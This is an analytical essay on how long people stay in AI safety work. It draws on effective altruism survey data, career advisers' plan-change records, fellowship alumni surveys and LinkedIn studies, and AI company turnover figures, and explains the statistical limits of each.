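0.90 × 0.93 × 0.85 = 0.71

On this basis, about 70% would stay for the rest of their careers, and someone with 40 working years ahead could expect to spend roughly 30 of them engaged. The calculation is correct, but the movement was too young to have data beyond the tenth year, and the last factor covers two-thirds of the period. If people instead kept leaving at 7% every five years after year 10, 63% would remain at year 30. If they left at the initial rate of 10% every five years throughout, 53% would remain. Most members were under 35 at the time, and Todd was unsure whether having children, buying a house or reaching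 middle age would cause many to drop off.

### After the collapse of FTX

Todd's estimates assumed that the movement would continue in roughly its existing form, and he noted that it had not yet been through a major public scandal. In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had been one of the movement's largest donors, collapsed amid a fraud scandal. A retention rate measured before then might not have held afterwards.

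Later surveys provide limited evidence about retention. Between December 2023 and January 2024, Rethink Priorities surveyed 398 people in the effective altruism movement, most of whom it reached by emailing respondents to the previous EA Survey. 39% said they were less engaged than a year earlier, and 29% said they were more engaged. About 4% had stopped working on any of the movement's projects, and 2.5% had stopped donating. These figures probably understate the losses because they include only people still willing to answer a survey about effective altruism. They are evidence that engagement fell among those who remained, but they don't provide a new retention rate.

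In the 2022 EA Survey, 84% of respondents thought it likely that they would still be involved in three years, and in 2024, 86% did. Only about 5% thought it unlikely in either year. The similar results do not suggest a crisis, but both surveys missed people who had already left, and intentions are a poor guide to behaviour. The member who followed up 38 acquaintances talked to many whose commitment had faded, and reported that most of them had once been very confident it would last. Highly engaged respondents were more likely than others to expect to stay, and in most of the earlier samples, highly engaged people did stay at higher rates.

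### Whether the pattern holds for AI safety

The clearest pattern in these data is that people who were more engaged at the start dropped out much less often. When Wildeford compared joining dates among survey respondents at all levels of engagement, about four in ten people disappeared over four to five years. Among the speakers at the 2014 retreat, one in 24 dropped out over six years. Some of that gap comes from the methods, since looking people up by name finds many whom a survey misses. But the same judges used the same method to assess everyone at the retreat, and the less engaged attendees still dropped out more often.

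There are several possible reasons, and they have different implications for AI safety. Deeply committed people may be harder to discourage. A job in the movement may also keep people involved by providing colleagues, a salary and a reason to attend events. Of the 24 speakers, 20 were working at effective altruism organisations in 2020. Highly engaged people have also often been involved for a while, so those who would have left early are already gone. The rate for retreat speakers would then partly reflect later years of involvement, like the 94% in the earlier example of a study that started two years late.

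If the movement's staff stay longer than its survey respondents because of commitment or employment, people in full-time AI safety jobs should stay at rates closer to the staff's. If the main reason is that the early leavers have already gone, new entrants to AI safety will leave faster than the staff figures suggest, even with full-time jobs. The data cannot separate these explanations, so a funder deciding whether to pay for new entrants should be wary of using a rate from speakers or established staff.

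Community data also count people as lost when they have left the movement but kept their safety jobs. This kind of error can be large, since the Centre later found 29 people it had lost track of. It may also have grown since FTX collapsed. In the Rethink Priorities survey, 31% of respondents said they had stopped referring to effective altruism while still promoting its projects or ideas, and such people may eventually stop answering the movement's surveys.

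Community data can also miss people who leave AI safety, and these errors are harder to see. Someone who moves from AI safety to preventing pandemics has left the AI safety workforce but may be just as committed to effective altruism. The 2018 count of acquaintances explicitly ignored changes of cause. Todd would not have counted people as drop-outs for taking a different job in order to do good, unless he and his colleagues thought the choice badly misguided. A researcher who moved to capabilities work believing it would help AI go well could therefore have left the field without being counted as a drop-out. Todd's definition will also tend to give lower rates than a count of job changes alone, because it requires someone to have left both the community and its kinds of work.

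A fixed correction can't convert community drop-off into a field exit rate, because the error depends on how many people leave the movement but keep their safety jobs, and how many leave their safety jobs but stay in the movement. The effect of initial engagement is more likely to carry over to AI safety than any particular percentage. Anyone measuring retention in AI safety should record whether each person enters through a permanent job, a short grant or a course, and report these groups separately. Otherwise, a change in the mix of entrants could look like a change in how long people stay.

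## What career advisers' records can and cannot show

Career advisers already hold much of the data a retention study needs. They know people by name, often from before their first job in AI safety, and often know when each person moved and where to. 80,000 Hours has kept such records for more than a decade. But it built them to measure how many careers its advice had changed, so they cover the start of a new career much better than what came afterwards.

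### Counting plan changes

For years 80,000 Hours' main measure was the "plan change", a career shift that someone attributes to its advice. Its *Plan change analysis and cost effectiveness* counts 107 significant plan changes by December 2013. To qualify, people had to report that 80,000 Hours had shifted their confidence in pursuing a particular mission, cause or next step by at least 20 percentage points, and staff had to find the story plausible. A student whose confidence in going to medical school rose from 55% to 75% could have qualified before applying anywhere.

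More than half of the 107 came from a survey in early 2014, which also asked whether people had followed through. According to 80,000 Hours, 28 of the 63 plan changers it analysed (44%) had taken significant steps, such as starting a new job. Eight had taken small steps, eight needed more time, two had run into difficulties and 17 did not answer. Measuring retention from the date of the plan change would therefore include people who had not yet started the new career and some who never would.

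80,000 Hours changed its definition of a plan change in 2015. Under its *New definition of a significant plan change*, people had to say that the organisation had caused them to change their intended career path in a way they thought would increase their lifetime impact. Someone who kept the same job but gave away an extra 10% of their income also counted. The total reached 1,854 plan changes by November 2016, according to its *End of year update on plan changes*.

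Since these changes varied so much in importance, 80,000 Hours also rated them. By 2018 it used ratings of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, based on how much good it expected from a change that would not have happened otherwise. Becoming an AI strategy researcher at a leading institute might be rated 100. Starting graduate school with AI safety in mind might be rated 10, as might being on track to earn $200,000 a year and donate much of it. About a quarter of the changes rated 1 were Giving What We Can pledges. From 2013 to 2018, the organisation recorded 1,986 changes rated 1, 133 rated 10, 20 rated 100 and one rated 1,000.

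These figures can't be used to count the people entering AI safety, even with the donors removed. Someone whose rating rose from 1 to 10 is counted under both ratings. The totals also depend on how hard the organisation looked for changes. It recorded 145 fewer changes rated 1 in 2018 than in 2017, mainly, it thought, because it had put less effort into finding them. For example, it had removed prominent survey appeals from its website.

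### Credit for future years

A plan change is only worth much if it lasts, so valuing one requires an assumption about retention. In its analysis of the first 107, 80,000 Hours assumed that people make a major career decision every four years. It multiplied the number of people by the minimum shift and by those four years:

107 × 0.20 × 4 = 85.6 years of work redirected

This assumes that nobody reverses course within the four years. If 15% of those remaining had reversed course each year, the total would have been about 63 years. The organisation also thought that many people would stay engaged for decades, which would have made the true value several times higher. It had a better basis for valuing donations than an assumption, because 80,000 Hours (2016) valued the 115 pledges it had prompted that year using an estimate from Giving What We Can that already allowed for drop-off.

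80,000 Hours listed the durability of plan changes among its key uncertainties and said it would keep tracking the 107. Its *We’ve caused 188 significant plan changes* (2015) reports that in the next annual survey, 13 people already on the list said again that the organisation had changed their plans, and that five of them seemed to have made a second significant shift. The organisation left all 13 out of the new total to avoid double counting. That was reasonable for its purposes, but a retention study would need to record what those five had moved away from. Five in 13 is not a usable rate of leaving, because people with a new change to report had more reason to answer, and a second shift need not take anyone out of a field.

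### How often old cases get a second look

80,000 Hours has rechecked old cases, at least the most important ones. In *How do you decide who to advise?*, a question-and-answer thread from December 2019, its head of advising said that during each annual review, staff contacted people who had made large plan changes in the past, and that they had followed some for years. They could not do this for everyone, since the impact survey drew more than 1,000 answers a year. She did not expect the follow-up data to be public, because it would be hard to publish much without identifying individuals.

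The organisation did publish how many changes rated 10 it had later downgraded:

| | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New changes rated 10 | 8 | 11 | 10 | 16 | 50 | 38 |
| Earlier ones downgraded | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 7 |

The seven downgrades in 2018 equal 7% of the 95 changes recorded in earlier years, but that figure is not an annual exit rate. 80,000 Hours also downgraded people who never followed through on an intended move, and so had never entered the field, and it revised ratings as it learned more about a case. Downgrades rose from zero to seven in a year when, by its own account, it became more rigorous about downgrading changes that hadn't worked out. The zeros in earlier years may mostly reflect a lack of checking.

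A larger revision in 2019 concerned how much credit 80,000 Hours deserved for plan changes, and had even less to do with people leaving. Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at the funder now called Coefficient Giving, asked some of the people behind the top plan changes what they would have done without 80,000 Hours. Some gave the organisation much less credit than it had claimed. According to 80,000 Hours' *Our mistakes*, five changes formerly rated 100 or more failed the stricter standard it then adopted, and Cotra estimated that the 2018 evaluation had overstated 80,000 Hours' impact on the changes it tracked by a factor of two. There were 21 changes in those top categories at the end of 2018, so counting the five as departures would give a loss of 24%. That would be a mistake, because a researcher who would have entered AI safety anyway can still be working in it ten years later.

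80,000 Hours replaced the ratings with two measures. It investigates "top plan changes" in depth, while "criteria-based plan changes" are quicker to assess and cover more people. Todd (2021), in *80,000 Hours Annual Review*, reported 12 new top plan changes and one removal for 2020, along with 188 criteria-based changes. The removed case no longer met the criteria, which again does not necessarily mean that the person had left.

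### The one direct check

For his 2020 review of drop-off in effective altruism, Todd and his colleagues also checked the about 27 people who had ever had a top plan change or a rating of 100 under the old system. They found that none had dropped out after an average of about two years. They were right to include people who had since lost their top rating, because a list of current top cases could have left out anyone who had done badly.

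With no exits among 27 people, the earlier formula gives a 95% upper bound of 10.5% over the two years, or about 5.4% a year. The sample is therefore compatible with losing 24% of people over five years, the period that funders care about, if that rate continued.

How people got onto the list is a bigger problem than its size. 80,000 Hours usually wanted evidence that someone had followed through before giving a rating of 100, which came an average of 1.2 years after the advice, so people who tried the work and soon quit were unlikely to qualify. Those on the list were also exceptional. The organisation had estimated that only about 300 people in its part of the movement had the ability and commitment that changes rated 100 typically required.

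Todd noted that people may be unlikely to drop out in the first couple of years after changing jobs. The 27 also worked in a range of careers, and, as in the rest of his review, a move from AI safety to another cause would not normally have counted as dropping out. The check is decent evidence that very few of the organisation's biggest successes abandon its kind of work within two years, but it provides almost no information about ordinary newcomers to AI safety.

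### Placements since the turn to AI

More recent records are closer to what a retention study needs because they concern jobs that people have taken, and a new job, unlike an intention, has a start date. In its 2022 user survey, 80,000 Hours counted a criteria-based plan change only if someone had taken a different job or graduate course and there was at least a 30% chance that they would not have done so without the organisation. The survey found 266 such people.

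In 2025 the organisation narrowed its focus to helping people work on the transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most things people can. This makes its new records more relevant to AI safety than the old ones, which included many donors and people working on other causes. In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours published several counts of activity and placements:

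- It knew of 142 people who had found an opportunity through its job board in 2024, and 40 more so far in 2025. These include grants and volunteer projects as well as jobs.
- Since restarting its headhunting service in 2023, it had run 491 searches for employers and learned of 24 placements that its work had helped bring about.
- Its advisers held 1,317 calls in 2024, which people rated 6.03 out of 7 for usefulness on average.

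The review gives no figure for how long anyone stayed. The organisation thinks the true number of job board placements could be up to three times the number it knows about, partly because it can take a long time to hear about a placement. This delay can also affect retention data, because if 80,000 Hours hears about a job a year after it started, someone who left after six months may never be recorded.

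Surveying employers avoids relying on answers from the people who were hired. 80,000 Hours surveyed 91 employers about its job board for its *Half-year update* on the second half of 2025, and learned of around 181 new placements. Among the 45 employers that gave usable answers, the board supplied about 21% of top candidates. The update also reports 647 "strong new leads" from headhunting, meaning people a hiring manager contacted and had not previously known about. These people would still have to get the job and stay in it to count as retained employees.

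High Impact Professionals, a nonprofit that helps experienced workers move into jobs with more social impact, estimated that it supported more than 50 career transitions in 2025. It also publicly corrected its earlier count by removing a small number of transitions that had not materialised. Other advisers should make the same correction, because counting planned moves that never happen inflates the placement rate. This only corrects the number of people who entered, so advisers need a separate record of those who took a job and left it a year later. High Impact Professionals plans to improve its follow-up of alumni in 2026.

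### What an adviser could calculate now

The easiest addition would be to ask employers a second question, whether the people they hired through the job board still work there. Employers that know whether they hired someone through the board can usually answer it. Everyone placed in 2024 will have reached two years by the end of 2026, so 80,000 Hours could soon calculate two-year retention with the employer for those whose employers reply. To measure retention in the field, it would have to exclude placements in other causes and find out where the leavers went.

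80,000 Hours also has survey answers from the same people at different times. In 2022, it gave people who had answered its 2020 survey a shorter version to collect updates. Suppose 100 respondents had AI safety jobs in 2020, 40 of them answered again, and 36 of those were still in the field. Retention over the two years could be from 36%, if everyone who didn't reply had left, to 96%, if they had all stayed. Looking up the missing 60 on LinkedIn and staff pages would greatly narrow that range.

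The most informative calculation would start from everyone an adviser spoke to. 80,000 Hours held 2,254 advising calls in 2021 and 2022, and its contact database was complete enough that it could email its 2022 survey to all past advisees. Staff could record whether and when each person first took an AI safety job, then check whether they were still in the field three years later. If one call in ten led to such a job, there would be about 225 people to follow. If 75% of them were still in the field after three years, the annual exit rate would be 9.1%, and the 95% interval for three-year retention would be 69% to 81%.

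The first round of looking people up would take about 190 hours at five minutes a person. That is about a fifth of the roughly 900 hours that a full-time adviser at 80,000 Hours spent on advising in 2018. The result would apply only to people who sought advice and whom advisers chose to speak to, and these people may well stay longer than other entrants. The organisation also emailed the survey to some applicants it had turned down, so it could look them up in the same way and compare the two groups. Successif and Probably Good, which also advise people interested in AI safety, could do the same calculation if they have kept names and dates.

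## Following the alumni of training programmes

Like an adviser's call records, a training programme's admissions list includes people before most of them have a job in AI safety, so it covers those who later leave the field and those who never get in. A whole cohort finishes at about the same time, which gives a natural starting date. A programme can find out what its alumni are doing by asking them or looking them up, and each method misses different people.

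### Asking alumni and looking them up

A survey can ask about things that an outsider cannot see, such as whether someone's main work is meant to reduce risks from AI, who pays for it and when it began. This makes it possible to apply the work rule, which counts people by what they do, whoever employs them. The weakness is that some alumni don't answer, and people who have left the field are probably less likely to. The response rate sets limits on how wrong the result can be:

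Lowest possible share = response rate × share of respondents in the field

Highest possible share = lowest possible share + (1 − response rate)

The share of alumni still in AI safety is lowest if everyone who didn't answer has left, and highest if they have all stayed. These limits are 10 percentage points apart if 90% of alumni answer, and 50 points apart if half do. Further analysis of the answers can't narrow that gap.

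Looking people up on LinkedIn, personal websites and staff pages doesn't require their cooperation, so it can cover many who would never answer a survey. But a profile usually gives an employer and a job title, so the search tends to rely on the employer rule, which errs in both directions. Profiles also go out of date. An independent researcher whose grant has run out has little reason to announce it, so the grant may look current for months.

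### What MATS alumni reported in 2024

MATS places its fellows with senior researchers for about three months, and most then stay on for an extension of several months. In early to mid-2024, MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. It received 72 responses, a rate of 46%, which implies about 157 alumni.

Of the 72 respondents, 35 (49%) were working or interning on AI alignment or control, meaning research on giving AI systems the right goals or limiting the harm they can do if they have the wrong ones. Another 21 (29%) were doing alignment research independently, bringing the total in safety work to 56 (78%). One respondent (1.4%) was working on capabilities.

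Applying the limits to these numbers gives a range from 36% (56 of 157 alumni), if all 85 people who didn't answer had left the field, to 90% (141 alumni), if all 85 were still in it. Neither extreme is likely, but ordinary assumptions also lead to very different results. If non-respondents were half as likely as respondents to be in the field, the overall share would be 57%. It would reach 80% only if about 82% of non-respondents were in the field, slightly more than among respondents. Giving What We Can's second round of questions reached only people who had stopped donating, which is a reason to doubt that non-respondents stayed at such a high rate.

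The 78% also depends on who counts as being in the workforce. Independent researchers count only if someone pays them for the work, and MATS did not report how many of the 21 had funding. Excluding all 21 lowers the limits to 22% and 76%. But some of the 15 respondents outside these three groups may belong in the workforce. For example, one alumnus was working on AI policy in the US government, which doesn't clearly fit under alignment, control or capabilities.

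The share working on capabilities is even less certain. MATS originally published 7%, based on five people, but later corrected this to one person in 72. Two of the five had not completed the programme in the period that the survey covered, and two others first answered in September 2024, too late for the published statistics. Adding the two late answers would give 3 of 74, or 4.1%, but MATS warned that this would be misleading because the 74 exclude other people who answered late. Even if non-response were not a problem, one person in 72 is compatible with a true share of up to about 7.5%. It is also unclear what counts as capabilities work. In the MATS alumni impact analysis, one of the three people who chose "capabilities" and had completed the programme in time described the job as alignment and pretraining.

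A MATS staff member later wrote that the programme's longitudinal career data show eight alumni in safety roles for every one in a capabilities role. If about 80% of alumni work in safety, as MATS now says, up to 10% would work in capabilities, seven times the survey's figure. Some alumni may have moved into capabilities work after the survey, and the two sources may define capabilities differently. But such a gap would also appear if alumni who had gone into capabilities work tended not to answer the survey.

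MATS followed up one later group more closely, the 36 fellows it supported through a four-month extension that ended in July 2024. About five months after the extension ended, it surveyed and interviewed 18 of them. Eleven (61%) were working full-time on AI safety, four (22%) were doing some safety-related work and three (17%) had not found employment. The other 18 fellows were not followed up, so the share of the whole group in full-time safety work could be anywhere from 31% to 81%.

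The extension had ended five months earlier, so the three without jobs would not yet count as having left under a six-month grace period. Most of the group had hoped to join a frontier AI company, one that builds the most advanced models, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned to do so and then did. It did find one person in a non-safety technical job at such a company.

### Where the 80% figure comes from

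MATS's best-known retention figure is that 80% of its alumni work in AI safety. This claim has appeared in at least four versions, which describe different groups of people.

The most precise version is in a mailing-list notice from Eric Dhan of MATS for a recruitment round closing on 18 January 2026. The notice gives the figure as 80% of alumni who finished before 2025 "working directly in AI safety/security". In a post for the same round, MATS leaves out the date limit and says that about 80% of alumni now work directly in the field, and that it has had 446 fellows so far.

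In January 2026 Ryan Kidd, co-executive director of MATS, gave a third version in *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. He said that 80% of the 446 had gone on to permanent jobs in AI safety, and added that some of these people were independent researchers living on grants. Later that year, after applications for the autumn programme had closed, the MATS home page still gave 80% as the share of alumni now working in the field, although the number trained had risen to more than 527.

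The date limit matters because, according to Kidd, about 75% of fellows stay on for another six months, and in some cases twelve. Someone who finished the main programme in August 2025 could therefore still be doing safety research in January 2026 with MATS's own support, which is weak evidence that the field has retained them. Limiting the figure to people who finished before 2025 removes most of this problem, so Dhan's version is the better one to use.

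The verbs also matter, because "have gone on to get" jobs describes a placement rate and "now work" describes a snapshot share, which excludes people who have since left. If 90% of alumni had found safety jobs and a ninth of those had since left, the snapshot share would be 80%, so the two statements can't both be exactly right unless nobody has left for good.

MATS doesn't explain in any of the four versions how it arrived at 80%. The most likely source is a search of public information. When a reader asked about the 2024 survey, MATS replied that the survey data were incomplete and that it was separately researching where each alumnus had ended up working, which it said was usually public. A search like this doesn't rely on alumni answering a survey, which 46% did, so the 80% would be better evidence than the survey's 78%. But how good it is depends on how MATS classified people at AI companies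 and what it did with alumni it couldn't find. If MATS couldn't find a tenth of the alumni and left them out, the true share could be anywhere from 72% to 82%.

### A second survey with inconsistent results

MATS surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 responses. An unsigned analysis, written to help improve how MATS selects its fellows, has a table grouping 106 of the respondents by the latest cohort they attended. Between 83% and 100% of the respondents in each cohort were at an AI safety organisation, which is about 101 people, or 95%, overall. However, the written summary below the table gives the range across cohorts as "50–80%+".

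The analysis does not explain the difference, and another column of the table casts doubt on how the answers were coded. That column puts between 50% and 100% of each cohort at a frontier AI company, or about 86 of the 106 people. For both columns to be right, at least 81 people would have to work somewhere that counted as both a safety organisation and a frontier company. The table also places all four respondents from the 2024 extension at frontier companies, whereas MATS's follow-up of 18 people from that extension found only one there. A coding error is a much more likely explanation than a few people having changed jobs in the meantime. Missing answers can't explain the high percentages, because the analysis counted them as a "no".

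Even with correct coding, this survey would not measure retention. About a third of the people in the table (33 of 106) came from the eighth programme or its extension. They had finished only recently, if at all, since the seventh ran in the winter of 2024–25. The analysis does not give a response rate, but 123 people would be 28% of the 446 fellows that MATS counted a few months later. Its anonymous author warns that the respondents were heavily skewed towards engaged and successful alumni, and suggests treating the results as an upper bound. Neither figure should go into an estimate until someone reconciles the table with the summary.

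### A net gain hides the people who left

Shorter courses can have far more alumni than fellowships. BlueDot Impact, which runs online courses about AI safety, estimated from applications that 18 of the 342 people (5%) it accepted onto its 2022 AI alignment course were already working on AI safety. Two years later, it checked each person's LinkedIn profile, website and blog posts for signs of work motivated by AI safety, and also sent a survey. It concluded that 123 were now working on AI safety roughly full-time, which is 36% of the 342, although BlueDot reports 37%.

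The 342 people all received an offer, but some may never have attended, and BlueDot says that in 2022 it had no idea who came to each session. The 36% is therefore not quite the share of people who took the course. Keeping everyone in the denominator is still the right choice for following a complete group, because dropping the people who lost interest would make the course look more successful.

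The rise from 18 to 123 is a net gain of 105 people, and a net gain is the difference between two unknown numbers:

Net gain = people who entered and are still there − original workers who left

The 123 workers counted two years later could include all 18 of the original workers and 105 new ones, or could all be new, so retention among the original 18 could be anything from 0% to 100%. BlueDot divides the 105 into 85 people who had expressed interest in an AI safety career and 20 who hadn't, which would make sense if all 18 had stayed. But it doesn't say whether they had, and it may have got 105 simply by subtracting 18 from 123.

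BlueDot's figures miss a larger group altogether. Someone who took the course in early 2022, started a safety job that autumn and left it in 2023 was outside the field on both dates, so comparing the two dates shows neither the entry nor the exit. If 20 people had done this, total exits would be at least 20, but BlueDot's figures would be the same.

The data are more useful as a measure of entry. Of the 324 people who were not working on AI safety at the start, 105 to 123 (32% to 38%) were doing so two years later. This is lower than MATS's 80%, mainly because the two programmes take people at different stages. A part-time course admits many people who are still finding out what AI safety is, while MATS chooses a small share of its applicants, many of whom already have research experience.

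### Profiles from nine fellowships

Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* uses the broadest set of alumni records. Clay went through the LinkedIn profiles of 647 participants and alumni of nine fellowships that he thought could lead directly to a job, including MATS, GovAI (which specialises in AI governance), and smaller research fellowships such as ERA and Pivotal. He found that about 80% were working in AI safety, which he noted was in line with the figure for MATS.

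Clay described that result as a rough indication. He had used AI tools to extract the data and then judged for himself whether each person worked in AI safety. A reader surprised by the high figure asked how he had defined working in AI safety, and Clay replied that he had no formal definition and had been "eyeballing it a bit". He agreed that it would be surprising if all nine fellowships kept people in the field as well as MATS did.

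The selection of profiles probably pushes the figure up. The dataset covers only people who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn. It has 218 profiles from MATS, about half of the 446 fellows that MATS reported in January 2026. People who have left AI safety have less reason to list a well-known fellowship, so the dataset may miss more of them. It also includes people who were still doing their fellowships. If Clay counted them as working in AI safety, they raised the share, although they are not evidence that alumni stay.

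About half of MATS fellows have no listed profile. If 80% of the fellows with a listed profile were in the field but only 60% of the others, the share for all fellows would be about 70%. Clay's method can't detect a difference like this because its dataset leaves out fellows without a listed profile. MATS could check, since it has everyone's name.

Clay also estimated that 4.5% of the fellows, or around 30 people, were at frontier AI companies but not explicitly on a safety team. Some may do capabilities research, and others may do safety work under a general title such as "member of technical staff". If the 80% includes all 30, removing them would lower it to about 75%. Fellows who went to work on capabilities at smaller companies would be in neither group.

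### Going from one fellowship to another

Clay's most reliable findings concern repeated fellowships, because a profile shows these directly and nobody has to judge whether the work was about safety. He found that 72 people, or 11.1%, had done another fellowship after the one that put them in the dataset. Another 80 entries, or 12.4%, were for people who had done one before. Since 139 people had done at least one other fellowship, 13 must have done one both before and after. The six programmes with more than 50 profiles differed considerably:

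| Fellowship | Profiles | Did another fellowship before | Did another fellowship after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 218 | 33 (15.1%) | 15 (6.9%) |
| GovAI | 118 | 15 (12.7%) | 12 (10.2%) |
| ERA | 84 | 8 (9.5%) | 17 (20.2%) |
| Pivotal | 67 | 8 (11.9%) | 10 (14.9%) |
| Talos | 62 | 11 (17.7%) | 12 (19.4%) |
| Apart | 52 | 6 (11.5%) | 9 (17.3%) |

The difference between MATS and ERA is too large to be due to chance. Clay suggests that ERA may be an earlier step towards other fellowships. His counts are probably too low overall because, he thinks, people are much less likely to list junior or less competitive programmes.

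A second fellowship can hide the fact that someone has not found a job. Suppose a fellow finishes one programme in March without an offer, starts another in June, finishes it in September and returns to software engineering. A survey in July would find him doing AI safety research on a stipend, and the first programme could report him as a success. He never got a safety job, so he should lower the placement rate but not affect the exit rate. One alumnus gave a similar answer in the 2024 MATS survey, describing their current work as a project at AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme, after just finishing an introductory fellowship elsewhere.

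At most, this could lower Clay's 80% to 69%, if all 72 people who did a later fellowship were still in it and he had counted them as working in the field. The real effect must be smaller, because many of those fellowships had already ended and some had presumably led to jobs. A second fellowship is not necessarily a bad sign. One reader pointed out that a fellowship provides money and mentorship for a career change, which may take some people three months and others six. It is best to report people in a later fellowship separately until they take a job, grant or funded degree.

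### What dates would add

Many other figures from training programmes are clearly placement rates. LASR Labs, a research programme, says in its recruitment posts that 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security. BlueDot now says that 25% of its graduates land impactful roles within six months, but this doesn't show how long they stay in them. Neither figure comes with both a date and the number of people it covers, so they can't be compared with the results from MATS or Clay.

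A snapshot share is closer to what a funder wants, but it mixes failure to enter the field with departures from it. Imagine three programmes, each with 100 alumni who finished two years ago, and 80 of whom work in AI safety today:

| | Programme A | Programme B | Programme C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took a safety job straight after finishing | 85 | 100 | 70 |
| Of these, still in the field | 80 | 80 | 56 |
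| Entered later and still in the field | 0 | 0 | 24 |
| In the field today | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Two-year retention of those who started straight away | 94% | 80% | 80% |
| Equivalent annual exit | 3.0% | 10.6% | 10.6% |

All three programmes could truthfully advertise that 80% of their alumni work in AI safety. Programme A has trouble placing people but loses hardly any of those it places. Programme B places everyone but loses them more than three times as fast as A. Programme C loses people at the same rate as B, but late arrivals offset the departures. A funder who treated 20% as the two-year loss from the field would be right about B, greatly overstate the losses from A, and be right about C only by coincidence. In a growing programme, a large share of recent alumni would also inflate the 80% figure.

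To tell these cases apart, researchers need to know when each person finished the programme, when each later job, grant or degree began and ended, and whether its main aim was to reduce risks from AI. They could then measure retention from the first job and use the Kaplan–Meier method to include recent alumni. The dates would also show gaps between grants, returns to the field and moves from one fellowship to the next.

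Clay may already be able to get much of this information, since people usually date the jobs on their profiles. He lists retention one, two and three years after a fellowship as an open question, thinks answering it would be quite straightforward, and offers to share the data with people who ask and explain why they want it. If 150 of the 647 had started a first safety job at least three years ago and 75% of them were still in the field, the 95% interval for three-year retention would run from 68% to 82%. The interval would not account for alumni who never listed their fellowship, so the analyst would also need to look up a sample of them from the programmes' own lists.

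## Estimating turnover from staff counts and reported departures

Funders can also study retention using information about employers. Outsiders can often find out how many people an organisation employs and how fast that number is growing, and journalists report some departures. These sources mostly measure turnover at organisations rather than how many people leave the field.

### What headcount growth hides

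Headcount changes only when people join or leave:

Change in headcount = arrivals − departures

A nonprofit that grows from 40 to 50 people in a year may have hired 10 people and lost nobody, or hired 25 and lost 15. Its staff page would show the same totals either way, but with an average headcount of 45, its turnover would be 0% in the first case and 33% in the second. Similarly, McAleese's estimate that the whole field grew from 400 to 1,100 FTEs in three years is consistent with an exit rate of either 5% or 20%, given enough new entrants.

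Anyone who knows the number of arrivals per departure as well as the growth rate can work out the turnover. A steadily growing company has a net gain of ln(1 + growth) people a year for each person on its staff. If it hires r people for each one who leaves, its net gain is also r − 1 times its departures. So:

Annual turnover = ln(1 + growth) ÷ (arrivals per departure − 1)

If a company starts the year with 100 people, grows by 152% and hires 22 people for each one who leaves, its headcount rises by 152, or 21 per departure, so about 7.2 people leave. If it grows at a constant percentage rate, its average headcount over the year is 152 ÷ ln(2.52), or 164, and turnover is 7.2 ÷ 164, or 4.4%. Dividing by the starting headcount of 100 would give 7.2%, which is too high because most of the people who could have left joined during the year.

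### Retention at the large AI companies

The growth rate and ratio in that example are Anthropic's. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reported them from an analysis by Zeki Data, a British company that used public information to track 20,900 people at ten AI companies. Zeki counted research scientists, several kinds of engineer and members of technical staff, but not managers, executives, interns or non-technical staff. OpenAI hired 5.7 people for each one who left in 2025, and its research and engineering headcount has grown by about 97% a year. Its turnover is therefore ln(1.97) ÷ 4.7, or 14.4%.

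SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm, measured retention directly from LinkedIn profiles. It found that 80% of the people Anthropic had hired at least two years earlier were still there two years after joining. The table shows SignalFire's two-year figures converted to annual ones, alongside the turnover implied by Zeki's data.

| Company | Two-year retention (SignalFire) | Equivalent annual loss | Arrivals per departure (Zeki) | Annual headcount growth (Zeki) | Implied annual turnover |
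|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 10.6% | 22 | 152% | 4.4% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 11.7% | about 2 | 27% | about 24% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18.1% | 5.7 | 97% | 14.4% |
| Meta | 64% | 20.0% | 3 | not given | – |

DeepMind is an example of how growth can hide departures. Its ratio fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026. If it had grown by a constant 27% a year, its turnover would have risen from 2.2% to 24%, but an outsider who saw only its headcount would not have noticed the increase.

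The 24% is very rough, however. When the ratio is close to 1, small errors in it change the estimate a lot, and a ratio of 2.5 would lower the estimate to 16%. DeepMind has probably also grown more slowly in 2026 than its average over several years. With growth of 10% and a ratio of 2, turnover would be 9.5%. Zeki also compiled its data in August, before the third quarter ended.

SignalFire's 80% retention figure for Anthropic converts to turnover of 10.6% a year, because SignalFire's wording describes people who had all had two full years in which to leave. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*, described the 80% differently, as the retention rate "for employees hired over the last two years". That group would include many people who had been at Anthropic for only a few months. If Anthropic had hired at a steady pace and 80% of the group were still there,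 about 21% would be leaving each year, twice the rate in the table.

### Why the two datasets disagree

SignalFire's annual loss figure for Anthropic is more than twice the turnover estimated from Zeki's data, and its figure for OpenAI is about a quarter higher. The difference in units does not explain these gaps, because converting Zeki's departures per person-year to the share of staff leaving within a year gives 4.3% for Anthropic and 13.4% for OpenAI, which widens the gaps slightly.

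The datasets cover different periods. SignalFire looked at 2023 and 2024, when OpenAI fired and rehired its chief executive and lost many of its safety researchers. Zeki's ratios for Anthropic and OpenAI are from 2025. Retention may have improved as the companies' shares became more valuable. Axios reported in *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* that some researchers want equity in Anthropic or OpenAI before the companies go public. If the hope of a payout is keeping people in their jobs, turnover could rise sharply once they can sell their shares.

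They also cover different people. SignalFire counts employees in general, including the sales staff, recruiters and managers whom Zeki left out. Meta's 64% covers the whole company, because Meta's AI division has no separate LinkedIn page.

Length of service matters too. At 152% growth, at least 60% of Anthropic's technical staff have been there for less than a year, whereas SignalFire followed each person for two full years. If people rarely leave in their first year, a very new workforce will have low turnover. But this can't explain the whole gap. Even if nobody left Anthropic in their first year and 20% left in each later year, which would match SignalFire's 80% retention, turnover at that growth rate would be about 8%.

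The growth rates are averages over several years, apparently since 2022, while the ratios are for one year. This mismatch could change the turnover estimate, but probably not by enough to match SignalFire's figure. Anthropic's turnover was 2.8% if its headcount grew by 80% in 2025, and 6.0% if it grew by 250%. With a ratio of 22, its headcount would have had to grow about tenfold in a year to match SignalFire's figure.

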